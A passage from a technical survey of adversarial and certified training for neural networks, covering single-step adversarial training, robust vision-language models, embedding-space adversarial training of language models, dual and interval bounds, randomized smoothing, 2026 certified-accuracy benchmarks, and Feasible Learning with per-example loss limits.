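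LIET, a single-step method from 2025, beats PGD training by 1.8 points under the PGD attack but loses by half a point under AutoAttack. SSAT, another single-step method, has a much larger gap between the two tests, scoring 51.5% under PGD and 38.3% under AutoAttack. LIET also does slightly better than FGSM-PGI on both datasets without storing any changes, so the extra memory needed to store them no longer seems worthwhile. Pan worked on LIET, the benchmark and the reset method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

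These scores partly hide catastrophic overfitting, because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images. That is probably why FGSM with a zero start scores 37% instead of zero. Evaluating in 16-bit arithmetic to save time can also make a network look more robust than it is. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that attacks computed in 32-bit arithmetic are significantly stronger.

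### Large vision models

Computation still limits adversarial training on ImageNet. *Generalist++* (2025), which is designed to balance clean and robust accuracy, used three PGD steps instead of ten and doubled the number of epochs so that training would converge. This takes eight times as many passes as nominal training on the original schedule, whereas ten steps would take 22 times as many. With a ResNet-50, the method raised clean accuracy from 64.0% to 65.5% and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.9 points over standard adversarial training.

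Many vision-language models get their image features from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, adversarial training of CLIP on ImageNet took about 10 hours on one A100 GPU for ViT-B/16 and six days on four A100s (576 GPU-hours) for the larger ViT-L/14. The method also needs a caption for each image, and generating these with the larger of two captioning models took about 10 days on two GPUs, or 480 GPU-hours.

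Making only the image encoder robust helps, but adversarially training the whole system helps more. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) compares three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The original, which had no adversarial training, had low robustness. A version whose CLIP encoder was adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet had medium robustness. The most robust version used adversarial training twice, first on web-scale data for the encoder and then when the full model learned to follow instructions about images.

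### Language models

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and a token can't be changed by a small amount. Continuous adversarial training therefore changes the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model, and PGD works as before. With 4,096 numbers per token, the change to a 100-token prompt has 409,600 entries and takes 1.6 MB. Storing the changes for 100,000 such prompts would take 164 GB, so recomputing them is the natural choice. The search can also change activations in later layers, which takes a similar amount of memory.

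However, this uncertainty set doesn't match the threat. Most points near a prompt's embeddings don't correspond to any text, while a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, may change whole sentences and be far outside the ball. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a partial explanation of why the training still helps. Fu and Wang study linear transformers that learn regression tasks from examples in the prompt, which are much simpler than a chatbot. For these models, they prove an error bound that gets smaller as the training radius in embedding space grows. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, so they add a penalty based on these values to the training loss.

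*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes WARDEN, which combines adversarial changes to the embeddings with distributionally robust optimization. WARDEN finds adversarial examples and then reweights them within a divergence limit, so that the hardest ones get the most weight. The adversary therefore controls how much each example counts as well as how it is changed.

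According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), adversarial training works against the types of attack used in training. Penalizing the gradient with respect to the embeddings usually takes less computation but can be less effective against targeted attacks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that earlier work had not studied PGD for the robustness of search models or of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training.

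## Training on a bound that need not be the best one

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, so certified training minimizes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss instead. Duality supplies such bounds, and by weak duality they hold even when the multipliers aren't optimal. Training code can therefore set the multipliers at every step by a rule that takes little compute, as RUB does with its fixed $t$, and store nothing for each example. Gradient descent then lowers the bound both by making the network more robust and by steering training toward networks on which the rule gives a tight bound.

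### A triangle for each hidden unit

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, start from the search for the worst change to one image, with every activation in the network as a variable. The only nonconvex constraints are the ReLU equations $h = \max(0, z)$. Suppose the input $z$ of a hidden unit is known to stay between $\ell$ and $u$. If both limits have the same sign, the unit is always on or always off, and its equation is linear. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and Wong and Kolter replace its equation with the smallest triangle that contains the graph:

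$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - \ell)}{u - \ell}.$$

This gives a linear program whose maximum is at least the true worst gap (the wrong class's score minus the right class's). Solving it exactly during training is impractical, because one epoch on MNIST would require solving 540,000 programs, one for each pair of an image and a wrong class.

A small network shows what the dual looks like. It has one input, which may move between $-1$ and $1$ around a starting value of 0, and two hidden units:

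$$g(x) = \max(0,\, 2x + 1) - \max(0,\, x + 0.5) - 2.$$

The true worst gap is $-0.5$, at $x = 1$, so the prediction is robust. The first unit's input ranges from $-1$ to 3 and the second's from $-0.5$ to 1.5, so both units are unstable. An upper bound on the gap needs a line above the first unit's graph, and the top edge of the triangle provides one, $0.75(2x + 2)$. The second unit has a minus sign, so it needs a line below its graph. Any line $\alpha z$ with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 will do. The gap is then at most

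$$0.75(2x + 2) - \alpha(x + 0.5) - 2,$$

which is largest at $x = 1$, where it equals $1 - 1.5\alpha$. The best slope, $\alpha = 1$, gives exactly $-0.5$, and every other permitted slope gives a valid but higher number.

These slopes are the free variables in Wong and Kolter's dual. There is one for each pair of unstable unit and wrong class, or up to 5,400 per image for the MNIST network counted earlier. Wong and Kolter always set them to $\alpha = u/(u - \ell)$, the slope of the triangle's top edge, instead of optimizing them. In the example, this slope is 0.75 and gives a bound of $-0.125$. That is looser than the best bound but still negative, so it proves the prediction robust.

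With this choice, computing the dual bound takes a single backward pass. As in backpropagation, the pass starts from the difference between the output weights of the wrong and right classes and works back toward the input. It multiplies the signal at each unit by 0 if the unit is always off, by 1 if it is always on and by $u/(u - \ell)$ if it is unstable. Write $v_j$ for the signal after unit $j$ and $v_{\text{in}}$ for the signal that reaches the input. Then

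$$g \;\le\; v_{\text{in}} \cdot x + \epsilon\,\|v_{\text{in}}\|_1 + \text{bias terms} + \sum_{j \text{ unstable}} |\ell_j| \max(0, v_j).$$

The first two terms are those of a robust linear classifier with weights $v_{\text{in}}$. If no unit is unstable, the last sum is zero, and the bound is exact and equals aRUB's estimate. The formula, including $\ell$ and $u$, is differentiable, so minibatch gradient descent can minimize it.

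Results in this field are usually reported as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no permitted change can alter the class. On MNIST with a radius of 0.1, Wong and Kolter's convolutional network reached 94.2% certified accuracy and 98.2% clean accuracy. Its accuracy under a PGD attack was 95.9%, so its true robust accuracy is between 94.2% and 95.9%. The same bound certified no test images for an ordinarily trained network.

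### Why the cost grew, and how random projections cut it

The backward pass needs the limits $\ell$ and $u$ for every hidden unit, and finding each limit is its own worst-case problem. Wong and Kolter compute them layer by layer with the same dual formula, which requires sending one vector through the network for every input value and another for every unstable unit. An MNIST image requires 784 vectors plus one for each unstable unit, and both the number of vectors and the work per vector grow with the network. Training for 100 epochs took about five hours, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as nominal training.

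Wong, Metzen and colleagues noticed in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) that the bound uses most of these vectors only to add up absolute values, and that random numbers can estimate such sums. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are independent draws from the standard Cauchy distribution, then $2R_1 - R_2$ has a Cauchy distribution with scale 3, which is both the L1 norm of $(2, -1)$ and the median of $|2R_1 - R_2|$. The code can therefore send a fixed number of random vectors, such as 10 or 50, through the network and take medians of the absolute values of the results. The amount of computation then grows linearly with the number of hidden units instead of quadratically. In a test on one convolutional layer, the exact calculation ran out of GPU memory at roughly 50,000 hidden units, while the estimate handled 4.2 million in under a second.

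An estimate can be too low, so the training loss is no longer a guaranteed bound. The final guarantee still holds because the bound is calculated exactly at test time, which takes much less memory when there are no gradients to store. On a small MNIST network, exact training gave 95.5% certified accuracy and training with 50 projections gave 95.0%. The projections also made training on CIFAR-10 feasible. A residual network reached 53.9% certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255, where the previous best was 20%, and 21.8% at 8/255. Each epoch took 28 minutes, so the full 60 epochs took about 28 hours.

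### Interval bounds and multipliers of zero

Interval bound propagation (IBP), a much simpler rule, computes a lower and an upper limit for every activation, layer by layer from the input to the output. If the input intervals of a linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, the output intervals have midpoints $W\mu + b$ and half-widths $|W|\,r$, where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, IBP applies the function to both limits.

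In the two-unit example, the first unit's output is between 0 and 3 and the second's is between 0 and 1.5. The gap is therefore at most $3 - 0 - 2 = 1$, which is too large to prove robustness. The bound combines the first unit's output at $x = 1$ with the second unit's output at $x = -1$, although both units receive the same $x$.

This crude bound is also a dual bound. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, treat each layer as an equation and attach multipliers to it. In the example the equations are $z_1 = 2x + 1$ and $z_2 = x + 0.5$. For any multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the worst gap is at most

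$$\max_{x,\, z_1,\, z_2} \big[\max(0, z_1) - \max(0, z_2) - 2 + \lambda_1(2x + 1 - z_1) + \lambda_2(x + 0.5 - z_2)\big],$$

where $x$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ vary independently within their ranges. The added terms are zero whenever the equations hold, so this maximum covers everything the real network can do. It also splits into three problems with one variable each, which makes it easy to compute.

| $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | Bound on the gap | Same as |
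|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Interval bounds |
| 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.125 | Wong and Kolter's fixed slope |
| 0.75 | −1 | −0.5 | The exact worst case |

Multipliers of zero leave nothing to connect the layers except the ranges, which is why intervals lose track of the shared input. A further advantage of this form is that the multipliers can be any real numbers, positive or negative. A weight update can make them worse but never invalid, unlike the budget-set multipliers, whose constraints involved the weights. (Predictor-verifier training relies on this freedom to let a second network choose them.)

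Setting everything to zero takes very little compute. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) timed training on a small MNIST network. Each epoch took 1.5 seconds for nominal training, 3.5 for IBP, 8.5 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps and 120 for the method with random projections.

One objection to interval bounds is that they are far too wide. In a layer of 100 units with typical random weights, $|W|$ multiplies the half-width by about 8. The ReLU then roughly halves intervals centered near zero, so the width grows about fourfold per layer. Wong and Kolter tried interval bounds on a random network with four such layers. The true range of one output was 1.81 to 1.85, but the interval bounds were $-11.68$ and 13.47. Wong and Kolter concluded that such bounds were of little use for robust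 classification.

That was true of random networks, but training changes them. Gowal and colleagues compared the IBP bound with a much slower mixed-integer solver on trained networks. For MNIST at a radius of 0.3, IBP alone certified 91.8% of test images and the solver 92.0%. For CIFAR-10, the figures were 31.6% and 32.0% at a radius of 8/255, and 44.1% and 50.0% at 2/255. So, at least at the larger radii, training had found weights for which the crude bound was nearly as good as an exact one.

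Gowal and colleagues found that they had to start with a radius of zero and raise it slowly. They also began with the ordinary loss and gradually shifted half of the weight to the worst-case loss. Merging the last linear layer with the subtraction of the two scores also helped. A hidden unit that adds the same amount to both scores then cancels out, whereas separate intervals for the two scores would count its uncertainty twice.

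### Choosing the slopes for each example

Linear bound propagation, which underlies the CROWN family of methods, uses the same pair of lines for each unstable unit as the triangle. Only the lower slope, $\alpha$, varies. The original 2018 CROWN sets $\alpha = 1$ if $u$ is at least as large as $|\ell|$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise. In the two-unit example, this gives a slope of 1 and the exact answer. The rule does not always give the best slope, however. For the one-input network that aRUB underestimated, the true worst gap is 0.3 and the linear bound is $0.3 + 0.1\alpha$, so the best slope is 0, but CROWN's rule gives 1.

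A later version, $\alpha$-CROWN, treats the slopes as per-example variables and improves them by gradient steps, clipping them to the range from 0 to 1. It can stop after any step because every slope in that range gives a valid bound. Each step repeats the whole bound calculation, so this is mainly a way to check a finished network. For the hardest images, $\beta$-CROWN adds a search that splits an unstable unit into an "on" case and an "off" case and bounds each separately. This is called complete verification because it settles every image given enough time, but the number of cases can double with each split.

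CROWN-IBP is a compromise that is fast enough for training. It uses intervals to compute $\ell$ and $u$ for the hidden layers, and a linear backward pass to bound only the final output (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). This avoids the separate calculation for every hidden unit that made Wong and Kolter's method slow. Many implementations also move gradually from the CROWN-IBP bound to plain intervals during training, so that the tighter bound stabilizes the early epochs.

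### Semidefinite bounds

For networks with one hidden layer, all the examples can share one set of multipliers. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) developed a certificate that does this in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* and trained it jointly with the network. If every input may move by $\epsilon$, the gap can rise by at most $\epsilon$ times the largest L1 norm of its gradient anywhere in the box. The certificate bounds this norm over every on-off pattern of the hidden units, so this bound does not depend on the image.

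Finding the worst pattern is a hard combinatorial problem. Its semidefinite relaxation is a convex program over a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and the dual of that program has one multiplier for each row of the matrix. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, and evaluating the bound mostly takes one eigenvalue calculation. A network with 200 hidden units trained on MNIST would have 985 multipliers for each of the 45 pairs of classes, or 44,325 in total, no matter how many images the dataset contains.

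Sharing makes the bound loose, because the certificate has to allow for a gradient that may not occur anywhere near the image. The certificate guaranteed 65% accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, well below Wong and Kolter's 94.2%, although their network was deeper and convolutional. On the small networks both methods could handle, Wong and Kolter got higher certified accuracy but lower clean accuracy.

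Later in 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, extended the idea to ReLU networks of any depth. They rewrote $h = \max(0, z)$ as $h \ge 0$, $h \ge z$ and $h(h - z) = 0$, and relaxed the products. This relaxation keeps some information about how pairs of units vary together, which the separate triangle relaxations ignore, but each image again needs its own multipliers. The method gave meaningful guarantees even for networks trained without regard to any certificate. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, proved that the relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions and explained why it is usually conservative for several layers.

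The matrix is the obstacle to scaling. With 784 inputs and 600 hidden units, it has 1,385 rows and 1.9 million entries for a single image, and a general solver has to work with all of them. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri et al., 2020) replaces the solver with a first-order method that never forms the matrix. The method finds the eigenvector it needs through repeated matrix-vector products, which ordinary forward and backward passes through the network can compute, so memory use is proportional to the number of activations. On two networks not trained for verification, certified accuracy rose from 1% to 88% on MNIST and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10. Each image still needs many iterations, so the method suits checking a network better than training one.

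### Certificates without dual variables

Two other approaches need no per-example dual variables. One is to use a Lipschitz-constrained network, which limits how fast its output can change. If the gap rises by at most $L$ per unit of Euclidean distance, then a gap of $-m$ guarantees the prediction within a distance of $m/L$, and computing this guarantee takes one forward pass. Parseval networks, for example, penalize weight matrices that stretch distances. The constraint restricts what the network can learn, because every layer has to respect the limit for all inputs, including ones that never occur. Without it, the guarantee is usually too weak to be useful, because multiplying the layers' separate limits greatly overstates how fast the whole network's output can change.

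Euclidean guarantees are also poorly suited to pixel-wise changes. On MNIST, a Euclidean ball needs a radius of 2.8 to contain the L-infinity ball of radius 0.1. Wong and colleagues report that the smallest distance between two digits in the dataset is about 3.24, so balls of that radius around different digits can overlap.

Randomized smoothing leaves the network unrestricted but changes how it makes predictions. It classifies many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and takes a majority vote. If the winning class has probability $p > 1/2$ under this noise, no change to the input shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the outcome, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This works for any architecture. By contrast, *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) notes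 that until very recently, interval and relaxation methods worked only for a narrow range of architectures.

Smoothing requires the most computation at prediction time. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same class, one can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is at least 0.9931, which limits the radius to $2.46\sigma$. With 100,000 copies the limit is $3.81\sigma$. A larger $\sigma$ also extends the radius, but the network makes more mistakes on the noisier images. The guarantee is also probabilistic, unlike those from duality.

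### Why looser bounds often trained better networks

Training on a tighter bound doesn't always produce a better network, even though a tighter bound overestimates the worst-case loss less and so should force the network to give up less accuracy. In 2018, IBP reached 32.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 21.8% for the tighter relaxation with random projections. IBP had the advantage of a larger network, which the slower method couldn't handle, but the pattern also appears in comparisons of many relaxations.

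Jovanović and Balunović (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trace the problem to two other properties of a relaxation, continuity and sensitivity. CROWN's slope rule, for example, can make a bound discontinuous. Suppose a unit's input ranges from $-1$ to $u$. When $u$ is just below 1, the lower line is flat and the lower limit on the unit's output is 0. When $u$ reaches 1, the line's slope switches to 1 and the limit drops to $-1$. A tiny change in the weights can therefore cause a large jump in the loss, and the gradient just before the jump does not reflect it. The interval limit, $\max(0, \ell)$, has no such jump.

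Sensitivity describes how erratically the bound changes with the weights. A linear bound multiplies slopes from many layers, and in Wong and Kolter's version each slope depends on the weights of all earlier layers, so a single gradient step can alter many slopes at once. Good weights may exist for the tighter bound, but gradient descent has trouble finding them. Jovanović and Balunović also tried to repair existing relaxations and found that improving one property often made another worse.

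*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) addresses the optimization problem directly by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. This smooths out the jumps and makes tight relaxations usable for training. The method's success supports the explanation, because smoothing changes the loss surface but not the tightness of the relaxation.

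The rule has exceptions at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the tighter method from 2018 beat IBP by 53.9% to 50.0%. Fewer units are unstable when the radius is small, so tight bounds are presumably better behaved there. Interval bounds still discard the connections between units.

### Combining bounds with adversarial search

Interval bounds constrain a network so strongly that its clean accuracy suffers, so recent methods deliberately relax them. SABR runs PGD to find a harmful point, then propagates intervals for only a small box around that point. In the two-unit example, PGD moves toward $x = 1$. A box from 0.8 to 1, one-tenth as wide as the full range, gives a gap of at most $3 - 1.3 - 2 = -0.3$. This is much closer to the true worst gap of $-0.5$ than the bound of 1 from the full interval.

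MTL-IBP is simpler still. Its loss is $\alpha$ times the interval loss plus $1 - \alpha$ times the loss on a PGD example (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the slopes). Lowering $\alpha$ moves the method toward ordinary adversarial training.

Neither training loss is a guaranteed upper bound, because a worse change may exist outside SABR's box and the PGD part of MTL-IBP can be too low. A separate verifier therefore has to prove robustness after training. All recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training still build on intervals, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

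### Certified accuracy in 2026

Kaulen and colleagues tuned each of the main methods with 300 training runs per benchmark. They looked for the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy instead of a single winning configuration. All the networks had the same seven-layer convolutional design. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. Where they list two networks for a method, the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

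| Dataset and radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.52 / 94.00 | 97.94 / 93.25 | 98.75 / 93.55 | 98.66 / 93.73 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 32.12 / 21.60 | 30.82 / 22.20 | 40.61 / 28.86 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

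Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of less than half a point as noise. At small radii, adding adversarial search helps a great deal. SABR tends to give the best clean accuracy there, and MTL-IBP the strongest guarantees. At 8/255 the methods perform similarly, and plain IBP is still competitive. Certified accuracy at that radius has risen by only about three points since 2018. Networks trained for a guarantee there also still have much lower clean accuracy than the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, which reached 87%.

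Much of the apparent progress between papers came from tuning. With better settings, CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of clean accuracy and nearly four points of certified accuracy over an earlier benchmark on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues found that gradually shifting from clean loss to certified loss, which later work had dropped, was important for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. Training at a larger radius than the one used for testing also strongly affected the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy.

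Wong and colleagues found that batch normalization loosened their bound, because it centers the inputs of hidden units near zero, where units are unstable. The 2026 networks nevertheless use it before every ReLU, because in interval training it helps balance the units that are on with those that are off.

The accuracies in the table are somewhat inflated because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test set, as is customary in the field. When they used a separate validation set for CIFAR-10, the trade-offs were almost always worse, though part of the difference may be because this left a fifth fewer images for training.

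Verification now takes substantial compute, as training does. The CIFAR-10 training runs lasted 160 epochs at 2/255 and 260 at 8/255, each on one H100 GPU. SABR and MTL-IBP also require passes for a PGD search in addition to those for the intervals. Verifying the ten selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took a total of 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut the total to 208 hours and did not change the selected trade-offs.

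How much a network depends on slow, complete verification varies with the training method. Kaulen and colleagues retrained earlier configurations for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and checked them with CROWN alone. For SABR, CROWN certified 46.3% of test images, while 64.1% withstood an attack, which left almost 18 points for complete verification to resolve. For IBP, the figures were 53.2% and 57.5%. Someone who needs a certificate for every new input and can't wait minutes for each may therefore be better off with a network trained with IBP.

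Scale is still a limit. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. At a radius of 1/255, its certified accuracy was 6.1%, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. But its clean accuracy was only 16%, compared with 51% for nominal training.

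## Storing one multiplier per example

Storing the added variables is practical when each example needs only one. Limiting every example's loss meets this condition, since each limit is one constraint with one multiplier. Even for ImageNet, the multipliers take only a few megabytes.

These limits apply to the training examples as they stand, with no uncertainty set around each input, so a model that meets every limit can still fail when an input changes slightly. The same multipliers can also enforce limits on worst-case losses, but training then has to search for the worst-case loss of each example or compute a bound on it.

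### From loss limits to weighted gradients

Ramirez and colleagues call their version Feasible Learning. It has no objective to minimize and accepts any weights that satisfy

$$\ell_i(\theta) \le \epsilon \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. With cross-entropy, a limit of 0.51 means that the model must give the right class a probability of at least $e^{-0.51}$, or 60%. Attaching a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ to each limit gives the Lagrangian

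$$\sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i\,(\ell_i(\theta) - \epsilon),$$

which training minimizes over the weights and maximizes over the multipliers. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw a batch $B$ and compute its losses.
2. For each example in the batch, set $\lambda_i \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta_\lambda(\ell_i - \epsilon))$.
3. Update the weights with $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_{i \in B} \lambda_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$.

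The multiplier update reuses losses from the forward pass. The weight update treats the multipliers as constants, so one ordinary backward pass through the weighted sum of losses gives the whole gradient. The multiplier update comes first because all multipliers start at zero, so the first weight update would otherwise do nothing.

Unlike the example weights in distributionally robust optimization, each multiplier depends only on its own example's losses, so the rows outside the batch can stay as they are.

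Suppose a model predicts the same number $\theta$ for every input, and the loss is squared error. The two training examples have targets 0 and 2, and each example's loss must be at most 1.5. Any $\theta$ between about 0.78 and 1.22 satisfies both limits. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ with $\eta_\lambda = 0.1$ and $\eta_\theta = 0.5$, and every batch contains both examples.

| Update | Loss, target 0 | Loss, target 2 | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | New $\theta$ |
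|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 2.250 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 0.975 | 1.025 | 0 | 0.278 | 1.268 |

By the third update both losses are below the limit, but $\lambda_2$ has only begun to fall and still raises $\theta$, to 1.268. The first example's loss is then 1.61, which is over the limit, so $\lambda_1$ becomes positive and lowers $\theta$. At the tenth update both multipliers reach zero, and $\theta$ stays at 1.02.

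Ramirez and colleagues mention PI controllers as a remedy for this overshoot. A PI controller also reacts to changes in the loss, so it lowers a multiplier sooner when the loss is falling quickly. It stores at least one more number per example.

### How Cooper handles a partial batch

Ramirez and colleagues trained their models with Cooper, an open-source PyTorch library for constrained optimization. Its indexed multipliers are designed for problems in which each batch contains only some of the constraints. The training code passes Cooper the amounts by which the batch's losses exceed their limits, along with the examples' row numbers. Cooper looks up only those rows, using the same PyTorch function as an embedding layer, and turns on sparse gradients. After the step, it replaces negative multipliers with zero.

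With plain gradient ascent, the other rows don't change. The earlier precautions about stale optimizer state and permanent row numbers still apply.

### Feasible Learning on images and preference data

For CIFAR-10, Ramirez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, with one multiplier for each of the 50,000 images. The network has about 11 million weights, so the multipliers add almost no memory. The table gives averages over five runs. Its "slack" rows use a variant that can relax individual limits, and its "clamped" rows use a loss without multipliers. Both are explained below.

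| Method | Limit | Test accuracy | Average test loss | Largest test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal training | none | 0.932 | 0.298 | 12.8 |
| Feasible Learning | 0 | 0.927 | 0.331 | 15.5 |
| Feasible Learning | 0.51 | 0.918 | 0.342 | 14.9 |
| Slack, $\alpha = 0.001$ | 0 | 0.928 | 0.309 | 7.2 |
| Slack, $\alpha = 0.001$ | 0.51 | 0.925 | 0.646 | 5.3 |
| Clamped and squared loss | 0 | 0.870 | 0.422 | 12.1 |
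| Clamped and squared loss | 0.51 | 0.881 | 0.522 | 8.8 |

Feasible Learning came within about 1.5 percentage points of nominal training, but it didn't keep every example's loss within the limit. With a limit of 0.51, the largest training loss was 5.0, compared with 2.4 for nominal training. The largest test loss was also higher. Setting a limit on every example therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets it, which can be confirmed only by computing the model's losses.

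The results were better for language models, where Ramirez and colleagues used the variant with slack. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 12,859 pairs of answers using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better answer in each pair. The largest test loss fell from 3.40 to 2.69, while the average loss rose from 0.395 to 0.424. With Zephyr, a 3-billion-parameter model, the largest test loss fell from 7.42 to 5.35 and the average rose from 0.402 to 0.457. They did little tuning for these runs because of the cost.

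The multipliers can also show which examples were difficult. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs labeled with ages, some training images ended with low errors but large multipliers. They included a blurred photograph, a photograph of an unusually old person, and one of a person who appears more than once with different labels. The final losses alone would not have identified these images, because the network had eventually memorized them.

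### When no model can meet the limits

If two identical photographs have different age labels, no model can predict both ages exactly. A limit of zero is then impossible to meet, so the multipliers for those photographs keep growing.

Lowering the limit in the worked example from 1.5 to 0.5 shows how this disrupts training. The best compromise is $\theta = 1$, where both losses are 1. Each exceeds its limit by 0.5, so each multiplier rises by 0.05 at every update. While the multipliers are equal, an update multiplies the distance between $\theta$ and 1 by $1 - (\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, so growing multipliers have the same effect as a rising learning rate. Once they sum to more than 2, after about 20 updates from zero, any small deviation from 1 grows at each update instead of shrinking.

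Ramirez and colleagues fix this by giving each example a slack variable $u_i \ge 0$. The limit becomes $\ell_i \le \epsilon + u_i$, and training minimizes $\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i u_i^2$. For fixed multipliers, the best slack is $u_i = \lambda_i/\alpha$, so the code doesn't have to store it. Only the multiplier update changes:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta_\lambda(\ell_i - \epsilon - \lambda_i/\alpha)\big).$$

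The last term shrinks the multiplier a little at each visit, so the multiplier stops growing when it reaches $\lambda_i = \alpha(\ell_i - \epsilon)$. In the impossible example with $\alpha = 1$, both multipliers settle at 0.5. Weight decay on a multiplier could invalidate a certified bound, but here it is harmless because it only softens the limit.

On 4,438 UTKFace photographs with a limit of zero, Feasible Learning had a test mean squared error of 0.47 (with ages scaled to unit variance), compared with 0.42 for nominal training. Slack with $\alpha = 0.001$ reduced the error to 0.38. But a second set of runs, apparently with the same settings, gave 0.41 for Feasible Learning without slack, so part of the improvement may be luck. With slack, the largest test error fell only from 12.4 to 11.4, still above the 11.1 for nominal training.

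Changing $\alpha$ only rescales the objective, so it can't change which weights are best, but it does change how quickly past losses fade from a multiplier. On CIFAR-10, $\eta_\lambda$ was 0.0001. With $\alpha = 1$, a multiplier loses 0.01% of its value per visit, or about 2% over 200 epochs, which explains why those runs were nearly the same as runs without slack. With $\alpha = 0.001$, it loses 10% per visit, so it mostly reflects the last ten epochs or so. In the table, the runs with this setting had much smaller maximum losses.

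### The same problem without multipliers

Inserting the best multiplier, $\alpha\max(0, \ell_i - \epsilon)$, into the Lagrangian with slack removes the multipliers too. What remains is

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{i=1}^N \max(0,\; \ell_i - \epsilon)^2.$$

This clamped and squared loss has the same minimum as the version with multipliers and doesn't require storing them, but its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 0.87 to 0.88. Ramirez and colleagues attribute this to the squaring, which enlarges the gradients of large losses and shrinks those of small ones. Some runs diverged at high learning rates, so the researchers used a tenth of the usual rate for this loss on both image datasets.

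On UTKFace, the learning rate may matter more than the multipliers. The multiplier step was 0.001, so with $\alpha = 0.001$ the printed update replaces the old multiplier entirely with $0.001\max(0, \ell_i - \epsilon)$. That gives the same gradient as the clamped loss, up to a constant factor, and such factors have little effect with the Adam-type optimizer used in these runs. But the test errors were 0.38 with multipliers and 0.57 with the clamped loss. If the code follows the printed formulas, the main remaining difference is the learning rate.

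The two methods are also equivalent in single-pass training. Each multiplier starts at zero and is updated once before its only use, so it equals $\eta_\lambda\max(0, \ell_i - \epsilon)$. The clamped loss with a carefully tuned learning rate is therefore the natural first choice for a short fine-tuning run.

### Rare examples and clipped multipliers

A model that meets a loss limit on every training example may still exceed it on new ones. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) studies models that must meet a loss limit with probability one over the data distribution while minimizing an average loss. Unlike an uncertainty set, which the user chooses, this distribution is unknown, and training uses only a sample from it.

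One of their examples has a single weight $\theta$. The problem is to minimize $(\theta - 1)^2$ subject to $\theta \le x$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1. The solution is $\theta = 0$, with an objective of 1. A training set enforces the constraint only at its points, so training returns the smallest $x$ in the sample. With 1,000 uniformly distributed points, that value is typically about 0.001, which makes the objective about 0.002 too low.

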